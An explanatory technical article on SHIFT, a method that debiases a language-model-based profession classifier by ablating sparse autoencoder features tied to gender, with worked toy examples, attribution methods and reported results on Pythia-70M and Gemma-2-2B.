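# Removing spurious correlations and bias by ablating dictionary features

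## What is an unintended cue, and what is a dictionary feature?

Ablating dictionary features is a technique for correcting a text classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong signal. The classifier is built on a language model, a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The technique splits those activations into thousands of simpler components, called dictionary features. A person or a second language model inspects the features the classifier relies on and marks those irrelevant to the task. The original language model then runs with the marked features switched off. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) introduced the method as SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. Nearly all earlier methods needed labelled examples that show which signal is the wrong one, and such examples are sometimes unavailable.

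### Two rules that fit the same data

The test case for SHIFT is deliberately extreme. The training data consist of short professional biographies of male professors and female nurses, and the classifier has to learn to tell the two professions apart. It can do this using mentions of dissertations, tenure, wards and patients, or using the pronouns "he" and "she". The pronouns alone are enough to classify every biography in this data correctly, because every man is a professor and every woman is a nurse.

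An unintended cue is a signal that predicts the training labels but that the designer does not want the classifier to use. Much of the literature uses the term "spurious cue" or "shortcut" instead. In this task, gender is the unintended cue and profession is the intended property. Marks and colleagues call training data in which the two always agree an ambiguous set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which studies the same situation mostly in images, uses the term complete correlation.

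Accuracy on an ambiguous set cannot show which rule the classifier has learned. If it scores 100% on a fresh batch of male professors and female nurses, it could be using either rule, because both give the same answer on every biography. A larger batch of the same kind would not help. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, make the general point that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

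The two rules give different answers for female professors and male nurses. Labels on such people are disambiguating labels, because even one female professor labelled "professor" is evidence against the gender rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, but even these few can be useful, since a training method can give them extra weight. An ambiguous set has no such examples, so *Diversify and Disambiguate* predicts that methods designed for milder correlations will fail when the correlation is complete. Its own method also uses unlabelled data in which the correlation does not hold.

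Researchers check what a classifier has learned by testing it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives the accuracy that three idealised rules would reach on this set.

| Rule | Male professors | Female nurses | Female professors | Male nurses | Whole balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only gender | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
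| Reads only profession | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half the biographies belong to each profession, so guessing at random or always naming the same profession gives chance accuracy, 50%. The gender rule does no better, even though it classifies every biography in the ambiguous set correctly.

Marks and colleagues also score the classifier's answers against the gender labels, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female". The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, which means that the answers carry no information about gender. As long as the classifier makes no mistakes on male professors and female nurses, its profession accuracy and gender accuracy on the balanced set add up to 150%, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

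Average accuracy can still hide differences between groups, where a group is one combination of cue and intended property. A score of 75% on the balanced set might mean 75% in every group, or 100% in three groups and 0% in the fourth. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, so it reveals such failures. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a standard image classifier reached 97.3% on Waterbirds on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a task of telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

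### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios* (2019) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and the title of an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or pieces of words). Professors are the largest class, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406.

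The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, which the classifier is not given. In a made-up example from De-Arteaga and colleagues, the opening sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, and the classifier has to predict her occupation from the later text about her degree and her experience in weight-loss surgery and patient support. The gender label comes from the pronouns. It is binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people who do not fit the two categories.

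The study was motivated by automated hiring. One of its classifiers, which looked only at which words a biography contained, recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than there actually was among the surgeons.

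The dataset has since become a standard test for methods that remove an attribute from a model. It suits this purpose because every text is real and has two labels, one for the task and one for the attribute, so a researcher can set the strength of the correlation between them by choosing which biographies to keep. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) lists it among the common benchmarks for concept erasure, which changes activations so that nobody can predict a labelled attribute from them. *MUtE* (2026) also uses it as a benchmark. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), however, the task is to separate attorneys from paralegals, and for some strengths of correlation the dataset had fewer than the 1,100 biographies per class that the experimenters wanted, so they made up the difference by rewriting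 the gender in existing ones.

Copies of the dataset differ slightly in size because some biographies became unavailable. LabHC's *Bias in Bios* has 396,189 biographies. The gender balance barely changes between copies. According to *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), women are 90.84% of the nurses and 45.10% of the professors.

Gender does predict profession in the full data, but much less well than in the ambiguous set. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 64,820 male and 53,290 female professors, and 1,735 male and 17,236 female nurses. A rule that used only gender would be right about 60% of the time on this data, while answering "professor" every time would be right 86% of the time. A researcher creates the ambiguous set by removing all the female professors and male nurses, about 55,000 people. The researcher therefore has the disambiguating labels, but withholds them from the method so they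 can be used to check it. This makes the test clean but artificial. Because there are only 1,735 male nurses, a balanced set for checking the method can contain at most 6,940 biographies from this copy of the data.

Calling gender a spurious cue is a judgment about what the classifier is for, and these counts alone can't establish it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang classified relied on causality. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold on new data. Others objected that the cue is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it does harm (80), or that a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave several reasons. Most nurses are women, so a classifier that uses gender will often be right about new nurses too, and the complaint against it has to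 rest on relevance or harm. Marks and colleagues also define the problem by intent, and object to an unintended signal even when it predicts well.

### Reading a language model with a probe

The classifier in these experiments is a linear probe, about the simplest kind there is. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Marks and colleagues used alongside Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, $d$ is 512. They took the activations at one layer, averaged them over all the tokens in a biography to get a single vector $\bar{x}$, and fitted a logistic regression:

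$$P(\text{nurse}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{x} + c)$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each of the $d$ numbers, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only $w$ and $c$, not the language model. If $\bar{x}$ carries information about both gender and profession, $w$ can use either or a mixture of both, and the labels in an ambiguous set don't determine which.

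Reading $w$ directly does not answer the question either, because it contains one weight for each of the 512 neurons (the individual numbers in the activation), and a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation in more legible terms. For an activation $x$ it gives

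$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that gives a direction in activation space, and together these vectors form the dictionary. The nonnegative number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which measures how much of direction $v_i$ is present in $x$. The vector $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input. The SAE error, $\epsilon(x)$, is the part that the sum and the offset do not reproduce. A dictionary feature (called a "latent" in many papers) is one direction $v_i$ together with its activation $f_i$.

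The dictionary is much larger than the space it describes. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 64 directions for every dimension, or 32,768 in all. With so many directions there are endless ways to write the same $x$, and the training loss picks out the ones that use few of them. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, which is everything on the right-hand side except the error, the loss is

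$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to exactly zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $v_i$ to compensate. Nothing in the loss refers to gender or professions, and the Pythia SAEs were trained on about two billion tokens of unlabelled general text.

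On the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output, these SAEs had an average of 54 to 108 of their 32,768 features active per token. Their reconstructions captured 85% to 96% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. The remaining 4% to 15% was in the error term, which has no features to inspect. Newer designs differ in the details. The TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

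Researchers want features that mean something, and sparsity is only a proxy for that. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. A feature is interpretable when a person can briefly describe what activates it and the description stays accurate on new text. *SAEBench* tests this automatically by having a language model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict which other passages activate it.

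People usually inspect a feature by looking at the passages from a large body of text on which $f_i$ is highest and at the tokens the feature promotes, meaning the words that the model becomes more likely to produce when more of $v_i$ is present. The website Neuronpedia displays both, and Marks and colleagues used it to inspect the features in their profession classifier. They ablated a feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", and kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN". Language models that judge features are given much the same evidence. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave theirs the five most strongly activating passages and the five most promoted tokens.

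People find these features easier to interpret than neurons. Raters gave the 30 features with the most influence on the Pythia profession classifier an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so a general audience might well do worse at interpreting the features. An interpretable feature can also fail to fire on some of the inputs it seems to represent. For example, SAEs sometimes learn a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S but misses a seemingly arbitrary 5%, because other features have absorbed those words.

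### Switching a feature off

Ablation means overwriting a feature's activation while the model runs. In zero-ablation the new value is zero. For a chosen set $S$ of features, the model carries on with

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

in place of $x$. In mean-ablation the new value is the feature's average $\bar{f}_i$ over some dataset:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} \left(f_i(x) - \bar{f}_i\right) v_i$$

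Either way, the feature's activation is now the same for every biography, so it can no longer help the probe distinguish between them. The two methods differ mostly in their side effects. A sparse feature is at zero on most tokens, so setting it to zero leaves the model in a fairly ordinary state. A neuron's typical activation is often well away from zero, so holding it at its average disturbs the model less than setting it to zero would. Marks and colleagues zero-ablated the SAE features in their classifiers and used mean-ablation for a comparison with neurons.

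Both formulas subtract only the features in $S$. Any information about gender in unselected features or in the error term $\epsilon(x)$ stays in $x'$, and the probe can still use it.

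## How can a cue be removed without labels for it?

The hard part of ablation is choosing the set $S$ without labels that separate gender from profession. SHIFT begins with the features that the classifier already uses to get its training data right, and has a person sort through them. Marks and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Compute a feature circuit, meaning the dictionary features, from all the relevant layers of the language model, that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set.
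2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous set while those features stay ablated.

Nothing in the first step refers to gender. But if the classifier relies on gender, features that represent gender help it classify male professors and female nurses correctly, so they appear in the circuit along with the features for nursing and academia. The person in the second step then has to tell the two kinds apart.

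### Measuring the effect of one feature

A toy classifier shows what the first step calculates. Suppose that a biography contains just two features. The feature $g$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $p$ is 1 for nursing content and 0 for academic content. The score for "nurse" is

$$s = 3g + p - 2$$

and the probability of "nurse" is $\sigma(s)$, so a positive score means "nurse" and a negative one means "professor". A female nurse scores 2 and a male professor scores −2, which makes the classifier perfect on the ambiguous set. A female professor scores 1 and a male nurse −1. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy on the balanced set is 50%.

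The direct way to find out how much $g$ matters is to set it to zero and see what happens. Marks and colleagues track the quantity $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for biography $x$. A low $m$ means a confident correct answer. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when the feature goes to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; f_i; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

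The "do" marks the ablation. The rest of the model then runs with the ablated activation, so the result includes every change this causes in later layers. Another version uses pairs of inputs. To study grammar, for instance, Marks and colleagues ran a model on "The teacher" and inserted the activation that the same node has for "The teachers". For biographies, which have no natural counterpart of this kind, they set the activation to zero instead.

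For a female nurse in the toy example, setting $g$ to zero lowers the score from 2 to −1 and raises $m$ from 0.13 to 1.31, an indirect effect of 1.19. Setting $p$ to zero lowers the score only to 1, an indirect effect of 0.19. A male professor has zeros for both features, so both effects are zero. The classifier therefore depends on gender about six times as much as on nursing content, and the calculation needed only profession labels.

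A real model has too many features to ablate one at a time, because each feature would need a separate run of the model on each biography. The Pythia classifier takes its input from the fifth of the model's six layers. There is one dictionary for the embedding (the model's initial representation of each token) and three for each of the first five layers, covering the attention output (which carries information between tokens), the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately), and the residual stream. These sixteen dictionaries contain more than 500,000 features.

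### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces those runs with a linear estimate. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a result depends on every number inside the network, gives the slope of $m$ with respect to each feature. Multiplying the slope by the size of the change gives the estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{atp}} = -f_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = -f_i \,(\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)$$

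The term in brackets is the slope of $m$ along the feature's direction. One backward pass gives this slope for every feature. Nanda introduced the technique in *Attribution Patching* and estimated that it would check each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster than direct tests would. Nanda recommended using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real interventions.

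The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes as $g$ falls to zero. In the toy example, the classifier already gives a female nurse an 88% probability of being a nurse, so lowering $g$ slightly barely changes $m$. Lowering it to zero, however, reverses the answer. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the start, so it estimates the effect as 0.36, when the true effect is 1.19.

Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the slope at several points between zero and the feature's actual value and averaging:

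$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = -f_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{N} f_i}$$

Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$. For the female nurse in the toy example, the three calculations compare as follows.

| Feature | True indirect effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ (woman) | 1.19 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
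| $p$ (nursing content) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs from a grammar task. Attribution patching was accurate for most features, but it underestimated the effects in the first layer's MLP and in the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits. They did not report a similar comparison for the profession classifier.

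Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the altered component, and little to the component itself. That may be why early layers are difficult, since more of the network comes after them. But the difficulty isn't always in early layers. When Pythia-410M had to identify which of two named people was receiving something, the unreliable estimates were concentrated in layers 11 to 15.

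Zhang and Wang ran both ten-step integrated gradients and attribution patching on nine combinations of model and task, and integrated gradients had a lower error in all nine. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 on the task with two names, the error fell from 18.1% with attribution patching to 3.3% with integrated gradients. For Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, it fell only from 51.7% to 40.6%, so integrated gradients can still be inaccurate. These tests were mainly on attention heads and neurons, and SAE features may behave somewhat differently.

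For SHIFT, underestimating a feature's effect is worse than overestimating it. An unimportant feature in the circuit wastes a minute of the inspector's time, but if an important gender feature is missing, nobody inspects it and it stays in the classifier. Zhang and Wang give an example of such an underestimate in GPT-2, where attribution patching ranked an attention head 27th although its true effect was the seventh largest.

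The extra accuracy takes more computing time. The method can treat all the features at one place in the model together, but it has to handle successive places separately, because shrinking an early feature alters the later ones. The added computation therefore grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the network. Zhang and Wang, who applied integrated gradients to one attention head at a time, put the computing time at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of eight billion parameters or more. They propose a correction that needs less computation and uses the curvature of $m$ (how fast its slope changes) as well as the slope. On the two-name task, it reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when applied in five steps.

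### From effects to a circuit

The estimates so far are for one feature at one token of one biography. In a grammar exercise built from a template, the third word always has the same role, and it makes sense to keep positions apart. The third word of a biography could be anything. Marks and colleagues therefore add up a feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, then average over biographies:

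$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{t} \widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; f_{i,t}; x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of biographies and $t$ runs over token positions. A feature that fires on "she" gets credit for every "she" in the text but appears in the circuit only once.

A feature enters the circuit if the absolute value of its score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1 for the Pythia classifier. Using absolute values means that the circuit also includes features that make the classifier worse. The circuits had 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, few enough for a person to read through. Marks and colleagues also estimated the strength of the links between features, which helps show how one feeds into another, but SHIFT ablates only the features.

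The threshold determines how many features the inspector has to review and which ones the inspector never sees. Many gender features that each score 0.05 could together have a large effect without any of them entering the circuit. Leaving out a feature for the intended property does less harm. In the toy example, with equal numbers of nurses and professors, $g$ averages 0.64 by integrated gradients and $p$ only 0.097, so at a threshold of 0.1 the circuit would contain only the gender feature. SHIFT would still work because it ablates only features in the circuit, which would leave $p$ intact.

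### The part of the activation that nobody can inspect

The calculation treats dictionary features as parts of the language model, although the model was trained without them. To do this, Marks and colleagues replace each activation with its SAE decomposition, including the error. The decomposition adds up to the original activation, so the model's output stays the same, but each $f_i$ and the error $\epsilon$ are now separate quantities, and the backward pass can compute a slope for each. The error is whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so if it were allowed to vary with the features, it would cancel any change in them, and every feature would seem to have no effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding the error fixed when they calculate the slopes for features.

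The error is scored with the same formulas and enters the circuit as a node if its score is high enough. Unlike a feature, an error node can point in a different direction on every token, so it has no single direction to examine. It also has no list of passages that activate it. A person therefore can't tell whether it concerns gender or nursing, and SHIFT does not ablate it.

Simply deleting them would do too much damage. In their grammar experiments, Marks and colleagues measured how much of a model's performance a circuit $C$ accounts for:

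$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ is the score when everything outside the circuit is held at its average, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when all nodes are held at their averages. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma's, whereas explaining half took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison overstates the advantage of the feature circuits, because one error node can hold as much information as hundreds of neurons. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the models' performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

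A second result from the same experiments is more encouraging for SHIFT. Ablating only a few features from the circuit eliminated performance on the grammar task even with every error node still in place, so the errors alone could not sustain the behaviour. This result may not carry over to gender in biographies, which is a more complex property than grammatical number.

Some of Gemma's features fire mostly on the marker that opens every text. They can have large effects on the output, but the words they promote are uninformative. Marks and colleagues could not interpret these features, so they excluded them from inspection and left them switched on.

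### Why accuracy can fall, and why retraining helps

Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the task, and set all of these to zero. Such judgments could be wrong, and even if they are all correct, ablation alone may not produce a good classifier, as the toy example shows.

| Biography | Original: $3g + p - 2$ | $g$ ablated: $p - 2$ | Retrained: $2p - 1$ |
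|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 2, nurse | −1, professor | 1, nurse |
| Male professor | −2, professor | −2, professor | −1, professor |
| Female professor | 1, nurse | −2, professor | −1, professor |
| Male nurse | −1, professor | −1, professor | 1, nurse |
| Accuracy on ambiguous set | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on balanced set | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With $g$ at zero, the classifier calls everyone a professor. Its answers used to match the person's gender every time and now match it half the time, which is chance, so the ablation did what it was supposed to do. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because it stayed at 50% on the balanced set and dropped from 100% to 50% on the ambiguous set.

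The error comes from the constant, which training set to −2 to suit a score in which women received three extra points. Without those points, no one scores high enough to be classified as a nurse. The scores still distinguish the professions, since both nurses score −1 and both professors score −2, so a cut-off at −1.5 would separate them perfectly. Retraining finds a suitable constant and a new weight for $p$.

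Mean-ablation would avoid the problem in this example. Half the people in the ambiguous set are women, so holding $g$ at its average of 0.5 turns the score into $p - 0.5$, which gives the right answer for all four groups without retraining. Mean-ablation may not be enough in a large language model, because ablating dozens of features in early layers can also disturb what later layers compute. Retraining can also compensate for some of that disturbance. In the experiments, the ablations damaged the Gemma classifier but not the Pythia one, and retraining raised Gemma's accuracy on the balanced set from 76% to 95%.

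Training on the ambiguous set a second time does not bring the bias back, even though this set caused it. Gender and profession both fit every label in the set. The first round of training could use both, and it settled on a mixture that leaned towards gender. After the ablation, $g$ is zero for everyone, so no weight on it can improve the fit, and only $p$ still predicts the labels.

This argument assumes that the ablation is thorough. If a missed feature or an error node still carries a faint trace of gender, $r = 0.2g$, retraining could arrive at $15r + p - 2$, which is the original biased classifier and also fits all the labels. Such an extreme outcome is unlikely, because a faint signal needs a large weight and ordinary training tends to build up strong signals first, but the ambiguous set doesn't rule it out.

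Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear probe and left the language model's weights fixed. If they had retrained those weights too, the model might have learned from the ambiguous set to represent gender without the ablated features.

### Choosing features by effect instead of correlation

On an ambiguous set, a researcher can't find gender features by the simpler method of looking for features whose activations correlate with gender, because every feature correlates equally with gender and profession. A feature for "she" and a feature for "hospital" would both look like gender features and like profession features. The two correlations would differ in a more varied set of biographies, but then the researcher would need gender labels.

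A second problem, which would remain even with perfect gender labels, is that a feature can track gender closely without the classifier using it. For instance, we could add a third feature $q$ to the toy example, equal to $g$ on every biography but with a weight of zero. It would correlate perfectly with gender, but ablating it while keeping $g$ would leave the bias unchanged.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They call a score observational if it depends only on activations and outputs recorded while a model processes ordinary text. Correlations, differences between class averages and the coefficients of a probe are all observational. An ablation may push activations in a direction that ordinary text never moves them. Two networks could therefore have the same activations and outputs on every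 recorded input and still respond differently to the same ablation. No observational score could distinguish them, however much ordinary text it used, but the slopes from a backward pass can, because those slopes are computed from the network itself.

Guo and colleagues then measured how much this matters in practice, using GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They ablated features one at a time and tested two ways of predicting the direction of the resulting change in output. Gradients predicted it correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, fitted to show how the output varies with the feature's activation, predicted it correctly in 17% to 35%.

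The probe's figures are well below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because of how it was tested. It read activations only at the last token of the prompt, where many features never fire. For those features it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a miss. The classifiers in SHIFT average over all tokens, so another comparison by Guo and colleagues is more relevant. When they fitted probes to activations averaged across the prompt, predictions of no change nearly disappeared, but the predicted direction was still the opposite of the gradient-based one in 16% to 54% of cases.

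Ranking features by an observational importance score can be misleading, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. Gemma-2-9B gives a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the score ranked first among 39 candidates changed the probability to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, but their broader test supports the same conclusion. They chose sets of up to ten features by different rules and ablated each set on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task.

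These scores all measured association with the model's own output. A correlation with gender is even further from what SHIFT needs, because it does not involve the classifier.

The effects of individual features on the output may not add up when the features are ablated together. Guo and colleagues ablated ten features at once on a prompt about the language of Italy. The sum of the individual gradient predictions implied that the probability of "Italian" would rise, but it fell. The same problem could affect SHIFT, which ablates 55 features at once in Pythia. Individual scores are good enough to shortlist features for inspection, but measuring the combined effect requires running the ablated model.

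Effect alone does not separate the cue from the intended property. In the toy example, both $g$ and $p$ affect the answer, but $g$ affects it more. If the classifier had relied mostly on nursing content, $p$ would have had the higher score. Ranking features by effect shows which ones the classifier uses, but someone still has to decide which ones it should use.

### What "without labels" covers

SHIFT uses profession labels but not gender labels or disambiguating labels. Each biography in the ambiguous set has a profession label, which is used to train the classifier, to calculate $m$ and for any retraining. Marks and colleagues did not use extra unlabelled biographies either. The method could therefore apply when disambiguating examples are impossible to collect, for instance because the texts for each class come from a different source, so the source alone reveals the class.

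Part of the information that disambiguating labels would have provided comes instead from the general text used to train the SAEs, which for Pythia was a public collection called The Pile. Such text includes many female professors and male nurses, or at least many women and men who are neither, so the SAEs can learn separate features for gender and profession. Training them only on the ambiguous biographies would not have pushed them to separate the two.

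The rest comes from the person, who knows that pronouns are irrelevant to whether somebody is a nurse. For Pythia, 67 judgments about features replaced labels on people. The person does not have to name the cue beforehand and can discover it while reading the circuit. But the experiment did not really test this, because Marks and colleagues had planted the gender cue themselves and knew what they would find.

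Automated versions of SHIFT sometimes use information about the unintended cue. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, the procedure first uses this information to select 50 features, and a language model then filters them. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but it requires someone to already know the cue and have data on it.

Marks and colleagues made one exception to their rule of using the balanced set only to measure SHIFT's results. They used it to choose which layer of Gemma the probe would read. For Pythia, they chose the layer by accuracy on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set. Many Gemma layers did equally well by that standard, so they chose layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst to the balanced set. This made the starting classifier as biased as possible and left the most room for improvement.

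Someone who needed SHIFT in practice would have no balanced dataset to test the result on. They could look at the list of ablated features and confirm that the retrained classifier still fits the ambiguous data, but a classifier that had gone back to using gender would fit that data too.

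## What happened when gender was removed from a profession classifier?

Marks and colleagues applied SHIFT to two profession classifiers, one built on Pythia-70M and the other on Gemma-2-2B. After retraining, both were about as accurate as classifiers trained on balanced data using labels that SHIFT doesn't need.

Each experiment started with a probe trained only on male professors and female nurses. Many features in the Pythia circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. Only a few relate to the professions, including one for nursing words and one for passages about science and academia. Marks and colleagues inspected the features by hand and switched off 55 of the 67 in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set, from the 2025 conference version of their paper. An earlier preprint covered only Pythia.

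| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
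| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels. A skyline is a comparison method that gets information the tested method lacks, here the gender labels of the balanced set. The gender columns, where 50% is ideal, describe this classifier's answers, not how much information about gender remains in the activations.

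Combining the profession and gender columns shows who benefited. Let $A$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the kinds of people in the training data, and let $D$ be the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. With four groups of equal size,

$$A = \text{profession} + \text{gender} - 50, \qquad D = \text{profession} - \text{gender} + 50$$

The results below may be off by a few tenths of a point.

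| Method | Pythia: $A$ | Pythia: $D$ | Gemma: $A$ | Gemma: $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Oracle | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

The original Pythia classifier was almost perfect on male professors and female nurses but classified only a quarter of the female professors and male nurses correctly. It labeled the rest according to gender. SHIFT with retraining raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses to 91%.

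The retrained classifiers still rely slightly on gender. They do 4 to 5 points better when gender and profession agree than when they disagree, while the oracle's two figures are about a point apart. Comparing 93.1% with 93.0% hides this gap, because the retrained Pythia classifier does worse than the oracle on female professors and male nurses but better on everyone else. Marks and colleagues also give only one figure for each cell and don't report variation over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

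### What the comparisons rule out

Ablating the same number of randomly chosen SAE features left every figure within half a point of the original, so the improvement depends on which features are ablated. But this is an easy test for SHIFT to pass, because ablating a random feature usually has no effect. Pythia's SAEs average at most 215 active features per token, out of 32,768, so a randomly chosen feature is, on average, already zero on more than 99% of tokens.

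A harder test would be to ablate the whole circuit without anyone judging its features, which would switch off only 12 more features in Pythia and three more in Gemma. The published table doesn't include this test. If ablating the whole circuit worked equally well, interpreting the features would have added little.

The feature skyline comes closest to this test. Marks and colleagues used the gender labels to pick, from the same circuit, the 55 or 43 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy. On Gemma, the skyline did better than the human selection on both profession accuracy (80.8% to 76.0%) and worst-group accuracy (56.7% to 50.0%). On Pythia, the two tied on profession accuracy at 88.5%, but the human selection did better on the worst group (76.0% to 62.9%).

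The skyline ranks features one at a time by their effect on gender accuracy. It does not search for the best combination, and it will remove a feature even if that feature also helps with profession. It is therefore not a true upper bound, despite its name.

The 62.9% is doubtful because the skyline's profession and gender figures for Pythia imply an average of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses. Neither group can score above 100%, so neither can score below 68.4%. Perhaps Marks and colleagues measured the separate groups on a different sample of biographies. Even at 68.4%, though, the skyline would score below the human selection.

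They conclude from this comparison that SHIFT picks the best, or nearly the best, features to remove. But the two selections had to be similar, because any two sets of 55 features drawn from 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 drawn from 46 share at least 40. The close match is therefore weak evidence about the quality of human judgment.

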